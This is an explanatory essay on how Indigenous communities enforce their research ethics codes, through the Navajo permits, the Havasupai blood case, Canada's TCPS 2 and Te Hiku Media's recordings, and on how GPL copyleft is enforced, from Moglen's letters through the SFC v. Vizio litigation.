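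The board's sanction was the loss of local support, which the project needed because it ran in the community's own schools and depended on families taking part. The researchers also had their own reason to comply, since a project that keeps its community's trust can follow the same population for years, and this one was still running two decades later. Kahnawake is good evidence that such a code can last, but weaker evidence that it changes anyone's behaviour, because the academics who signed it had helped to write it and might have worked in much the same way without it. Von Stein raises the same objection to studies of treaties.

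The OCAP principles came from a similar setting in 1998, when the First Nations members of a committee overseeing a national health survey wanted rules for data about their communities. OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership means a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of a study, from choosing the question to storing the results. Access means a community can see data about itself, wherever the data are kept. Possession is physical custody of the data.

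Indigenous communities enforce their codes mainly by holding the data themselves. Canadian law does not generally treat facts about a group as the group's property, so a claim of ownership would be hard to take to court. An organisation that keeps the files on its own servers does not need to go to court, because outsiders must apply to it for access. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which now looks after OCAP, runs its own surveys on reserves and in northern communities, and researchers who want the unpublished records have to come to its data centre and accept its conditions. It can refuse a bad proposal before the research starts, but it has much less power over a university that already holds First Nations data from an older study.

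### The Navajo Nation's permits

The Navajo Nation has gone further and put its research rules into law. Its legislature, the Navajo Nation Council, passed a Health Research Code in 1995, then amended and renamed it in 2002. The rules are statutes within the Nation, though no federal or state statute is aimed at the same conduct. Since 1981, American courts have narrowed tribes' civil authority over outsiders, but they have preserved it over outsiders who enter into agreements with a tribe. A signed research permit therefore records the terms and strengthens the Nation's legal position.

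Federal rules on human research also leave stricter tribal law in place. The *IRB Procedures Manual* (2025) of Diné College, the tribal college that serves the Navajo Nation, cites this provision in telling staff to apply Navajo law alongside the federal standards.

The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board, set up in 1996, runs a twelve-phase process described in its *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators*. The table groups the phases by what the Nation can withhold at each point.

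| Stage | What the researcher must do | What the Nation can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Win resolutions of support from local communities, schools or clinics, and a letter from a tribal programme | A place on the board's agenda |
| Review | Give a ten-minute summary and answer questions; the board decides in private | The research permit |
| Data collection | Report every quarter and every year | Renewal, because a permit lasts one year |
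| Analysis | Present early findings and discuss them with tribal staff | Approval of the final report |
| Publication | Submit the manuscript; five members must vote for it | A letter of approval |
| Afterwards | Hand over the data and present the results to the communities that supported the study | Support for the next study |

The yearly permit matters because a single approval at the start would leave the board with nothing to withhold once the researcher had the samples. The researcher depends on the board until the end, since the board renews the permit, votes on the manuscript and may be asked to approve another study. Quarterly reports raise the chance of detection, the p in the compliance condition. Reading every manuscript also raises it, because the board can spot a use that nobody agreed to.

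The board also serves as the IRB for the Navajo Area of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that runs many of the Nation's clinics, according to its *Message from Chair*. A researcher who avoids the board therefore has trouble getting access to patients and medical records too. This allows the Nation to set demanding terms. According to notes on a University of Arizona website, the tribe owns the data, the reports and even the equipment bought for a study.

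Genetic research is the one field that the Nation closed altogether. In August 2001 a council committee met with the board and told it to prohibit genetic studies until the Nation had a policy on them. The formal moratorium followed in 2002. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* (Claw, Dundas and colleagues, 2021) reports that a driving concern was the lack of guidelines to prevent harm and respect Navajo values. *Genetic Research Involving Navajo People* (Begay and colleagues, 2020) credits the moratorium with effectively protecting Navajo citizens from potential harms.

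The council meant the ban to last only until it had amended the code. In 2018 it set up a working group to write the missing policy, but the pandemic stopped the group's meetings for more than a year. A resolution proposed in November 2024, Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services and Naabik'íyáti'* (2024), would keep the group at work until the council lifts the moratorium. It also asserts the Nation's ownership of any intellectual property or other outcome of genetic research on Navajo people, plants and animals. Navajo Nation Council's *Approved Agenda* (2026) for the group's May meeting still listed the policy document for "review and planning".

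Other tribes have written harsher penalties into their codes. The Tohono O’odham Nation, in southern Arizona, forbids research without a permit and imposes civil penalties for violations. The ban also covers collecting materials "wherever located", although a tribe would find it hard to enforce that against a laboratory in another state. *59.05.060 Reservations and Termination*, from the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians in North Dakota, allows the tribe to stop the publication of data that misrepresent it and to turn away other researchers from the offender's institution.

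That last penalty can be unfair to a colleague who did nothing wrong, but it is a clever way to make up for poor detection. A tribe cannot watch a laboratory several states away. The university's managers can, and the penalty gives them a reason to, because one careless professor could end the whole institution's access.

### Australia and southern Africa

The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS), a national research body and archive created by Parliament, published guidelines for ethical research in 2000. It asked researchers to consult communities, negotiate with them and put the result in a written agreement. AIATSIS revised the guidelines in 2012 and replaced them in 2020 with a code based on Indigenous self-determination, Indigenous leadership, impact and value, and sustainability and accountability.

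Parliament created AIATSIS, but that did not make its guidelines law. They have force because AIATSIS and other institutions control things that researchers want. AIATSIS holds a large archive of recordings, photographs and manuscripts, and it sets conditions on their use. University ethics committees consult the guidelines, and the Australian Research Council, a main funder of research outside medicine, expects the projects it funds to follow them. In the Northern Territory, outsiders also need a permit to enter Aboriginal land under land rights law from the 1970s. That law lets a land council turn away an anthropologist for the same reasons as any other visitor, although Parliament did not write it to regulate research.

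The San of southern Africa have far fewer ways to keep researchers out. In 2010 a team published the genomes of several San men from Namibia in the journal *Nature*. San organisations complained that nobody had consulted them, and that some of the accompanying text was private and insulting. In 2017 San leaders in South Africa launched the San Code of Research Ethics, written with help from a lawyer and an EU-funded research project. The code rests on five values: respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. It requires researchers to bring proposals to the San councils first and to report back on what they found.

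The San can refuse to work with an institution whose researchers break their code, and in extreme cases they may list offenders in a published "black book". Either sanction would embarrass a university, but San communities are small, poor and spread over several countries, and a researcher turned away by one group could approach another. The code's European connection has helped it more. The project that helped produce it also wrote a general code for research in poor settings, and in 2018 the European Commission made that general code a reference document for the projects it funds. A researcher in Germany or Spain who might not worry about the black book would still worry about losing a European grant.

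### What Arizona State did with Havasupai blood

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 a tribal member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) who had worked with them since 1963, about an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, and the tribal council approved a study in May 1990. Between 1990 and 1992 researchers took blood from more than 200 people. In return, ASU let 15 members attend some summer courses for free.

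The fullest account of what followed is in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), although the judges had to view the evidence in the tribe's favour at that stage and no court ever decided who was right. Markow wanted to study schizophrenia as well. Martin told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but he did not rule it out. She applied for a schizophrenia grant almost at once and won it. The diabetes research, which the Havasupai believed they had agreed to, ended when she published a paper in November 1991 concluding that the tribe's members varied too little genetically to link their diabetes to genes.

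Researchers at ASU, the University of Arizona and elsewhere kept using the frozen blood. They published on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people began in the canyon. Tribal leaders saw that belief as the basis of their rights to the land.

The breach came to light by accident, more than ten years after the first samples were taken. Martin, who thought the project had ended long before, learned in 2002 that the genetic work had continued, and he complained to university officials when he heard of a new dissertation that used the blood. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman who had given blood, attended the student's public defence and asked whether he had permission to use it. A university investigation later found two dozen published articles based on the samples, according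 to Amy Harmon's New York Times report, reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). The articles had been in print for years, in journals that the tribe had no reason to read.

On 9 May 2003 the tribe used the sanction it had and banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation. Three days later it told the university that it would hold a press conference. ASU, which had already promised an investigation of its own in April, then offered to pay for a jointly chosen outside investigator if the tribe called off the press conference. The investigator, a Phoenix lawyer, delivered a 152-page report that December.

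Lawsuits took much longer. In August 2003 lawyers for 29 members had offered to settle for $45,000 each, about $1.3 million in total. The tribe later sought $50 million, and a larger group of individuals sought $10 million. A judge dismissed both cases because the claimants had not given the facts that an Arizona statute required to support the sums they named. The appeal court reversed that decision in November 2008. On 20 April 2010 the Board of Regents, which governs the state's universities, agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each. By then ASU had spent $1.7 million fighting the suits, so the two sums together were well over the $1.3 million first sought.

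The settlement also brought a formal apology, the return of the 151 remaining samples, scholarships, and help seeking money for a clinic and a high school. Tilousi wept as an official unlocked the freezer that held the samples. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) said the lawsuit had led ASU to make great efforts to improve its oversight of research.

Markow always defended her work as ethical, and her case is stronger than most accounts suggest. About 100 donors signed a form agreeing to research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", and schizophrenia is a behavioural disorder. She told Harmon that she had kept the form simple because many Havasupai spoke English as a second language and few had finished high school. But donors who came to help with a diabetes study, and heard mostly about diabetes, would have had little reason to read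 the phrase so broadly. The phrase is also harder to apply to research on ancient migration. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) points out that the settlement left open what consent researchers need before they reuse stored samples.

Drabiak-Syed (2010) argued in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* that American law did not recognise the harm to a tribe's identity and cohesion when outsiders misuse its members' blood. The federal court had already thrown out the claims the tribe brought on behalf of all its members. A written agreement on later uses would have given the Havasupai an ordinary contract claim instead of a dispute about what a vague consent form meant.

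The case set no legal precedent because the parties settled, so any effect on other universities had to come through the people who approve and carry out research. For *Genomic Justice for Native Americans* (2013), Nanibaa' Garrison, a Navajo geneticist and bioethicist, interviewed genetics researchers and chairs of university review boards about how they saw the case. Such interviews record what people think a scandal means for their work, but showing that it changed the work would require comparing consent forms and refused proposals from before and after 2003.

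Arizona has made the clearest change on paper. The Board of Regents' Policy 1-118 requires documented consultation with a tribe, and the tribe's approval, for any research project that engages it, even if the project is unfunded or does not study people. The University of Arizona has written the policy into its own procedures, and it does not accept consultation with federal agencies or individual members in place of the tribe's government. The Board, which the Havasupai sued, has thus adopted much the same rule that would have protected them. The policy applies to every public university in the state, most of which had no part in the original study.

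### How a funder made consultation compulsory

Canada adopted a similar national rule without a lawsuit or a statute. Three federal agencies fund most academic research there, and universities that want their money must follow their joint ethics policy, the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*. The first edition, in 1998, had a section on Aboriginal peoples, but the agencies offered it only as good practice because they had not yet consulted those peoples enough. The health research agency issued firmer guidelines for its own grants in 2007. The second edition (TCPS 2), published in 2010, replaced the section with a full chapter, Chapter 9, that set requirements.

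Under Chapter 9, researchers must engage with a First Nations, Inuit or Métis community whenever their work is likely to affect its welfare. That includes work on its lands, studies that recruit people because they are Indigenous, and studies that use Indigenous identity to analyse results. Researchers must tell their university's ethics board how they will engage with the community. They must also learn and respect the community's own research codes, such as Kahnawake's, even if they never signed them.

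The policy covers all research at an institution that takes agency money, including projects the agencies don't fund. A sociologist with no grant has to comply if the university's chemistry department has agency grants. Losing agency money is a much larger sanction than any single community could impose, and the university has to check that its researchers comply.

An ethics board checks mainly at the start, when it reads the researcher's plan for engagement. After that it usually gets a short report once a year, and it may hear little of what happens in the village unless someone complains. Because of Chapter 9, a researcher who ignores the community now risks refusal by the ethics board at home, where careers depend on approval. A researcher who consults politely and then does as he likes is less likely to be refused.

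### How often does published research follow these codes?

Few studies have measured how often researchers follow Indigenous communities' codes. The best-known, *A Global Assessment of Indigenous Community Engagement in Climate Research* (David-Chavez and Gavin, 2018), examined 125 studies that drew on Indigenous knowledge of the climate. In 87 per cent of them, outside researchers used the knowledge while its holders had little part in the work or its decisions. Few of the studies reported following ethical guidelines or giving communities access to the findings.

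The study covered many countries, including places with no code and no gatekeeper, so its figure does not measure compliance with any particular set of rules. It also relied on what researchers reported in their papers, and journals seldom require them to say who approved what, so some projects will have involved communities more than their papers show. Still, climate researchers who collect local knowledge usually work through interviews and visits, which a community could refuse. If so many of them could leave communities out of the decisions, many communities were not using their power to refuse, or had nobody whose job it was to use it.

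Interviews in the United States point to a similar weakness. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* (2023) draws on 42 interviews with tribal leaders, clinicians, researchers and review board members. They discussed approvals and written agreements as working tools, but also described remaining gaps in the governance of genomic data. The National Congress of American Indians' *Research Regulation in AI/AN Communities* listed the enforcement of a board's decisions among the broad policy questions that tribal review boards face.

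### Delay, academic freedom and who speaks

Complaints about delay are fair. A Navajo study needs several local resolutions before the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board will review it, then at least a month's wait for the permit, and later up to a month for board members to read a manuscript. The board's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 20 January listed the previous August's minutes for approval, which suggests that months can pass between meetings. But the same agenda included a manuscript on how well an antibody and a maternal vaccine protect infants against a common respiratory virus, so research of obvious use to Navajo families does get through.

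The genetics moratorium is the harder case. The Nation has high rates of some genetic diseases, and a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of public research funding, contrasts the moratorium with that need. Claw and colleagues put Indigenous people at less than 0.05 per cent of participants in genetic studies worldwide, so medicine built on those studies may serve them badly. Defenders of the moratorium reply that earlier studies took samples for decades and seldom offered a clear route to better treatment. That was a good reason for a pause in 2002, but it is weaker now that the pause has lasted more than two decades. The existence of the Nation's own working group suggests that its leaders agree.

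Scientists have also objected on grounds of academic freedom. In a column excerpted in *Havasupai blood case marks a loss for science*, the journalist Jeremy Laurance called the Havasupai settlement a victory for the tribe and a defeat for science. Markow argued that genetics often advances through studies that seem to have no bearing on a particular disease. If every new use needs new permission, some of those studies will never happen. David Karp, a medical researcher in Texas, asked Harmon whether scientists would have to build "some massive database of people's wishes".

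This objection mixes control over samples with control over findings. Limits on what scientists may do with someone's blood are ordinary, and few people would expect a drug trial to give the company unlimited use of leftover samples forever. The power to block publication of findings, which the Navajo board has and the Turtle Mountain code grants, is more troubling. A tribe could use it to suppress a paper about pollution from a business it owns, or about a failing clinic.

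Chapter 9 handles this better than a veto does. If researchers and a community cannot agree on what the data mean, the researchers must either let the community state its view or report the disagreement accurately in the publication. Scholars may also study the conduct of Indigenous governments critically without those governments' approval. But without a veto, the community cannot stop a paper it finds hurtful. Tribes that remember what ASU published have reason to find that unacceptable, and a sovereign government that controls its own territory does not have to accept it.

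It can be hard to say who speaks for a community, and many of its members may not know about a rule made in their name. Claw and colleagues surveyed 690 Navajo people in 2018 and 2019 about a moratorium that had been in force for sixteen years, and 63 per cent had not known it existed. Asked whether to lift it, 46 per cent were unsure. People who knew of the moratorium were more inclined than others to lift it, and more willing to give samples under certain conditions, such as review by community leaders. The researchers recruited at public meetings, door to door and online, so the sample does not represent the whole Nation.

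However, the Navajo rules come from an elected council, and few people in any country could describe its rules on medical research. Native Hawaiians have no government that Washington recognises as it does a tribe's, so they had to work differently. When a proposal to map a Native Hawaiian genome drew protests, civic clubs passed resolutions calling for a moratorium, but they had no power to withhold a permit.

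Relying on territory also leaves out people who live elsewhere. Only 47 per cent of Navajo people in the 2010 census profile lived mainly on the Nation. A hospital in Phoenix or Albuquerque can invite a Navajo patient into a genetic study without asking the board, and the patient may want to join. Canada's policy covers part of this gap because it applies to researchers through their universities, wherever the work takes place. American tribes have mostly had to rely on the goodwill of hospitals outside their borders.

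### When the data are already out

All of these codes work by requiring researchers to ask first, and they weaken once samples or data are held elsewhere. ASU had passed Havasupai samples to other institutions before the tribe knew of any problem, and the banishment order could not reach them. Genomic databases are designed to share data, and funders encourage researchers to deposit theirs, though a committee at the National Institutes of Health still reviews applications for individual records from dbGaP, the main American archive. Garrison, Barton and colleagues found in *Access and Management* that tribal leaders worried about who owns the data once they are shared and how sharing affects tribal sovereignty.

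No Indigenous community gets researchers to follow its codes on the open internet, but Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, was able to control the use of recordings it held itself. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used it to build its own speech recognition system. It kept the recordings on its own servers under a licence that reserves their use for projects that benefit Māori, so companies that wanted them had to ask, and Te Hiku could refuse.

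In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, much of it from the internet. OpenAI's breakdown by language listed 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded, without identifying the recordings. In *OpenAI's Whisper Is Another Case Study in Colonisation* (2023), members of Te Hiku's team asked where the audio had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to use it. They objected that a company with no ties to Māori could take the language, build a product on it, and sell the product back to people whose grandparents had been punished for speaking the language at school.

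The complaint had little leverage behind it because OpenAI needed no interviews, land access or further recordings that Te Hiku could refuse. Since the sources of the data were undisclosed, nobody could show that it included a particular speaker's voice or station's archive. In terms of the compliance condition, both the chance of detection and the sanction were close to zero. Only its own sense of what was right, or a fear of bad publicity, could have kept OpenAI from using Māori speech.

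Research ethics policy does not help here, partly because OpenAI is a company. Chapter 9 also does not require researchers to engage with a community before they reuse data that are already publicly available. That exemption was presumably written with census tables and published books in mind, but it now also covers decades of broadcasts, oral histories and language lessons that communities put online for their own children.

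Indigenous data specialists have tried to attach conditions to the data themselves. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics in the use of Indigenous data. Local Contexts supplies digital labels that communities can add to a recording or museum record to explain, for example, that it is sacred or meant only for women. An archivist who sees the label may respect it, but a program that copies millions of web pages will not detect it unless someone has built the program to check for labels.

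Te Hiku can still refuse access to recordings it has never put online. But it is a broadcaster that works to get the language heard, so much of what it makes has to be public.

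## Why do companies comply with open-source licences?

Te Hiku could control its Māori recordings only while it kept them off the internet. Programmers who publish open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, give up that kind of control but keep the copyright. A company that builds their code into a product therefore needs their permission to sell it, and a court can halt its sales if it breaks the licence terms.

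### How copyleft works

Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler turns it into an executable, which a machine can run but people can barely read. Customers who get only the executable cannot easily repair the program or change what it does.

Richard Stallman, an American programmer, had founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) to give users that freedom. He wrote the first GNU General Public License (GPL) in Boston in February 1989, according to WatersTechnology's *Court case probes open-source licenses as movement stands at crossroads*. Its copyleft terms work in three steps:

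1. Copyright law forbids people to copy, change or distribute a program without the copyright holder's permission.
2. The GPL gives everyone that permission in advance, on the condition that anyone who distributes the program also supplies the source code under the same terms.
3. Anyone who breaks the condition loses the permission, and every copy they distribute after that infringes copyright.

The GPL imposes no duty on a company that only runs a program or changes it for private use. A company can therefore keep its changes to Linux secret while it uses them only on its own servers, but it has to supply the source code if it sells the modified Linux inside a router.

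Linux uses the second version of the licence, GPLv2, published in 1991. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 televisions with Linux installed, it distributes a copy with each one, so it needs permission from the copyright holders. Section 3 of GPLv2 gives permission "provided that" the manufacturer either includes the source code or makes a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone who asks. The televisions probably contain other open-source parts too. The examples below come from the list for a real set in PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*.

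| Part of the television | Licence | What the manufacturer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the manufacturer's changes | GPLv2 | Complete source code, including the scripts that control compilation and installation |
| BusyBox, a bundle of small system tools | GPLv2 | The same |
| GNU C Library, which most other programs on the set rely on | LGPLv2.1, a milder copyleft licence for shared components | The library's source code, and a way to combine a changed version with the programs that use it |
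| The manufacturer's own home screen, if it is a separate program | The manufacturer's choice | No source code, though the LGPL may require some compiled files |

If the manufacturer supplies nothing, section 4 of the licence ends its permission. People who have already bought a television keep their rights, but the manufacturer has no right to sell more. Suppose gathering the code would cost $50,000 in engineers' time, and a court order halting sales before Christmas would cost $2 million. Under the compliance condition, the manufacturer should comply if it thinks the chance of such an order is above 2.5 per cent, even if openness earns it no goodwill. Complying could cost much more if a chip supplier prepared the software and never handed over the source.

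Programmers wrote the rule that companies must publish their source code, but copyright law already provided penalties for breaking it. Legislatures passed copyright laws to stop unauthorised copying, and none of those laws requires a company to publish its source code. Stallman made publication a condition of the permission that companies already needed to copy the software. An American court can order an infringer to stop selling and, if the infringement was wilful, award up to $150,000 for each registered work. Museum associations and the San councils had no comparable sanction for breaches of their codes. However, no agency looks for GPL violations, so a copyright holder has to find the breach and act on it.

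### Letters before lawsuits

No American copyright holder sued to enforce the GPL in its first 18 years. Eben Moglen, the Free Software Foundation's lawyer and a Columbia law professor, explained why in *Enforcing the GNU GPL* (2001). He had enforced the licence dozens of times in about ten years, always through private negotiation. When a company resisted, he told it that many people wanted him to make an example of somebody, and asked whether it wanted to be the example. He wanted violators to comply and give some assurance that they would keep complying. He never insisted on damages and rarely asked for a public admission.

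Moglen's legal position was strong. He argued that the GPL was a licence and not a contract, so a violator was distributing the software without permission rather than breaking a promise. A company that persuaded a judge to strike down the GPL would have lost its own permission to distribute the software. It could win only by showing that it needed no permission, which is hard for a company that has copied a whole program.

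In two early cases, companies released source code under private pressure. In the late 1980s the computer maker NeXT added support for the Objective-C programming language to the FSF's compiler and hoped to release its part only as compiled files. The FSF's lawyer objected, and NeXT published the source. In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular Linksys home router ran Linux, and after public complaints Linksys's owner, Cisco, released the code. Volunteers used that code to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system for routers that is still in use. Households can use it to block advertising on every device, and Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports and defends open-source projects, cites this as proof that the licence benefits people who cannot program.

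Moglen's account is limited because he was a lawyer describing his own successes. Private settlements leave no public record, and he could count only the violations reported to him. But his preference for settlement became the norm. National Law Review observed in 2021 that open-source disputes rarely reached court because advocacy groups usually resolved them first.

Even without the source code, a programmer can often detect a breach by extracting identifying text, such as a program's name and version number, from the compiled software on a device. Anyone can buy the device in a shop, so enforcers don't need the company's cooperation, as they would to inspect a museum's storeroom or a university freezer. Checking whether the code a company supplies is complete takes more work, because someone has to try to compile it.

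### What the courts settled

For years it was unclear whether courts would uphold open-source licence terms (FOSS Force, *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case*, 2025). The first important ruling came from Germany. Harald Welte, who co-wrote Linux's firewall software, discovered that Sitecom was selling a wireless router that contained his code without providing the source or the licence text. In 2004 a regional court in Munich ordered Sitecom to stop distributing the software unless it complied with the GPL, and in May it upheld the order over Sitecom's objection. The judges accepted the GPL's conditions as valid under German law. They also held, as Moglen had argued, that if the conditions had been invalid, Sitecom would have had no permission to distribute the software at all.

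The Munich order was only a preliminary injunction. In 2006 Welte won a full judgment in Frankfurt against D-Link, which had stopped violating the GPL but refused to pay his costs, arguing that the licence was unenforceable. The court ordered D-Link to pay his costs.

American enforcement began in September 2007, when the Software Freedom Law Center, which Moglen had founded, sued Monsoon Multimedia on behalf of BusyBox's developers. About a month later, FOSS Force reports, Monsoon agreed to publish the code, appoint a compliance officer, notify its customers of their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against Xterasys and Verizon ended in similar settlements. These settlements set no legal precedent because no judge ruled on the licence. In 2010 a New York judge awarded $90,000 in damages against Westinghouse Digital Electronics over televisions containing BusyBox, and ordered it to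 surrender its remaining stock. But Westinghouse had stopped defending the case, so nobody had argued its side.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) answered the main legal question in the United States, which was whether an open-source licence's terms are merely promises or are conditions on the permission it grants. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. A company copied some of the files into its commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the project's licence required it to keep. The project used the Artistic License rather than the GPL, but the legal question was the same for both. If the terms were promises, Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract and would struggle to show financial loss, since he gave the software away. If they were conditions, the company had infringed his copyright and a court could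 order it to stop.

The trial judge treated the terms as promises rather than conditions. The appeals court disagreed, partly because the licence gave permission "provided that" users met the terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. It also rejected the idea that authors who charge nothing have no economic interest to protect. The company later settled and agreed to pay Jacobsen $100,000. GPLv2 also uses "provided that" in section 3, so the decision gave American copyright holders a good argument that the licence is more than a request.

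Winning did not always bring the code back to the community. Rob Landley, one of the BusyBox developers who had sued, later wrote that he knew of no code that a dozen lawsuits had added to the project. He then wrote Toybox, a replacement under a permissive licence, which lets companies reuse code without publishing their changes. Google later adopted it for Android. Companies that dislike copyleft can also build on FreeBSD, a free operating system with permissive terms, as Sony did for the PlayStation 4. The GPL therefore screens out some companies as well as constraining those that accept it, the same problem that Von Stein identified in treaties. Some companies that comply chose Linux knowing the terms and would have shared their code anyway, because having others maintain a change takes less work than reapplying it to every new version.

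### An enforcer who wanted money

Thousands of people own copyright in parts of Linux, and any of them can enforce the GPL. The community could not stop one of them from enforcing it in a way that others disliked. GPLv2 made this worse because a single mistake ended a company's permission to distribute the code, and the licence had no provision for restoring that permission once the company corrected the mistake.

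In 2015 the FSF and Software Freedom Conservancy published the *Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement*. Enforcers who follow them seek compliance first, treat lawsuits as a last resort and never put financial gain ahead of users' rights. They may ask a violator for their reasonable costs but may not take money to overlook a violation. The Principles also encourage enforcers to give GPLv2 violators the second chance that the FSF wrote into GPLv3 in 2007. Under that provision, which resembles the graduated sanctions Ostrom described, a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of a copyright holder's notice permanently regains its licence.

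From about 2014 Patrick McHardy, a former leader of the team that maintains Linux's firewall code, pursued companies in Germany, often over small licence breaches. He typically asked a company to sign a declaration, enforceable under German law, that it would pay a penalty for any further violation. He could then point to another breach in the same products and demand the penalty. His former colleagues suspended him from the core team in 2016 and endorsed the Principles. In 2017 a large group of Linux developers publicly adopted GPLv3's second chance for violators for their own contributions, and Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook made a similar commitment soon afterwards.

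The suspension hurt McHardy's standing, but he kept his copyright. In 2018 he withdrew a claim against the device maker Geniatech after appeals judges in Cologne expressed doubts about it. His former colleagues also sued him, and a 2022 settlement made enforcement over the firewall code subject to a majority vote of its core team. McHardy's defenders could fairly reply that the companies he pursued were in breach, and that many had ignored polite letters for years. A demand for money gets a manager's attention faster than a request for source code. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid Linux, and the developers wanted them to keep using it and contributing to it.

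### A television buyer goes to court

Enforcement by copyright holders is also limited because most of them have neither the money nor the inclination to sue, and the people who want the code are often customers who own no copyright in it. Software Freedom Conservancy has spent years trying to establish that customers can sue too.

A Conservancy employee bought a Vizio television in March 2018 and found no source code with it. By the Conservancy's account, as reported by PPC Land, Vizio promised to supply the code by the end of that year. It then sent six versions, none of which would fully compile, and the Conservancy answered each with a report on what was missing. In January 2020 Vizio's representative wrote that its chip supplier should soon have more. The Conservancy wrote six more times over the next five months and got no reply. In July 2021 it bought three more models, none of which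 came with source code.

The Conservancy sued in California on 19 October 2021. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier American suits over GPLv2, according to DLA Piper (2026), but the Conservancy sued as a buyer, for breach of contract. It has asked only for the source code, not for money. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, noted that the suit came with an extensive press kit, partly to teach users what rights the GPL gives them.

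The Conservancy has argued that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, made partly for the benefit of buyers, who can therefore enforce it as third-party beneficiaries. It has also argued that Vizio made a separate contract with the Conservancy, because a menu on the television offered source code on request and the Conservancy asked for it. Owners could reach that menu only after connecting the set to the internet and agreeing to let Vizio collect data.

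Vizio replied that the GPL is a copyright licence and that only copyright holders can enforce it. It moved the case to federal court, which hears copyright claims, but in May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton sent it back. She reasoned that copyright lets an author stop copying, and that a right to receive source code is close to the opposite. The Conservancy was therefore suing over an additional promise, which a state court could hear.

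She also described the duty to supply source code as a promise, not a condition of the licence, which is in tension with *Jacobsen*. If other courts agreed with her, buyers would gain a contract claim, but programmers might lose the copyright remedies that made Moglen's letters persuasive. The risk is probably small, because she was deciding only which court should hear the case, and section 3 of the licence still contains the words "provided that".

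Back in state court, Vizio asked for judgment without a trial. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* explains California's three-part test for third-party beneficiaries. The outsider must benefit from the contract, that benefit must have been one of the parties' motives for making it, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the third part, and it had good evidence. The FSF had long told the public that only copyright holders could enforce the GPL, and Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy had once written that the copyright rules were "the only remedy to enforce the license".

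Moglen's distinction between a licence and a contract helps Vizio too. The lawyer Mitchell (2021) pointed out in *SFC v Vizio Complaint* that the Conservancy presented the GPL as a classic contract in which each side gives something to the other. But sponsors' past statements about a licence cannot settle what the programmers and companies that used it expected. In December 2023 Judge Sandy Leal refused to end the case. She found no wording in the licences that excluded buyers, and thought the facts needed a trial. The FSF's executive director, Zoë Kooyman, has since said that users should be free to enforce their right to source code by any available legal means.

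In December 2025 the judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower question the company had raised, whether the licences required it to give owners what they needed to reinstall modified software on their televisions and keep the sets working. The Conservancy relied on GPLv2's definition of source code, which includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". The judge found the licence unambiguous. Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) requires Vizio to make the code available for people to copy, change and use "in other applications", but not to let them reinstall it on the set with all its features intact.

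Her reading is persuasive, partly because the FSF addressed this problem separately in GPLv3. TiVo sold video recorders that ran Linux and came with the source code, but the machines would not run modified versions. GPLv3 therefore requires makers of consumer products to supply the information needed to install modified versions. Linux stayed on GPLv2. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, welcomed the Vizio ruling, saying that GPLv2 covered publishing code, not access to hardware, but added that Vizio's original failure to publish was "obviously not ok".

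The Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant because it had never claimed that a television must keep working after its owner changes the software. But in a written answer during the case, it had asked for files that would let a person of ordinary skill install the program on the same device with all its original features. The judge reasonably took this to raise the issue. The Conservancy still maintains that buyers are owed the installation scripts Vizio itself used.

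It is still undecided whether a buyer can sue at all. In a tentative ruling on 4 December 2025, the judge indicated that Vizio owed the code under a direct contract, formed when the Conservancy's systems administrator asked for it, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). She did not make that ruling final. The court postponed a trial due to start on 12 January 2026 because an older case needed its time (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). On 17 February the judge sent both arguments to trial. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* reports that she found disputed evidence about what the licence was meant to do, and about who had asked Vizio for the code and when.

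The court then scheduled the trial for August 2026. In June, *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) reported that the result could matter to carmakers, whose dashboards also run open-source software. No verdict is on record, and the last confirmed step is the February order. In early September the Conservancy's case page still described the case as ongoing and gave the trial date as "late 2026", but its last dated update was from February, so it is weak evidence of what happened in August.

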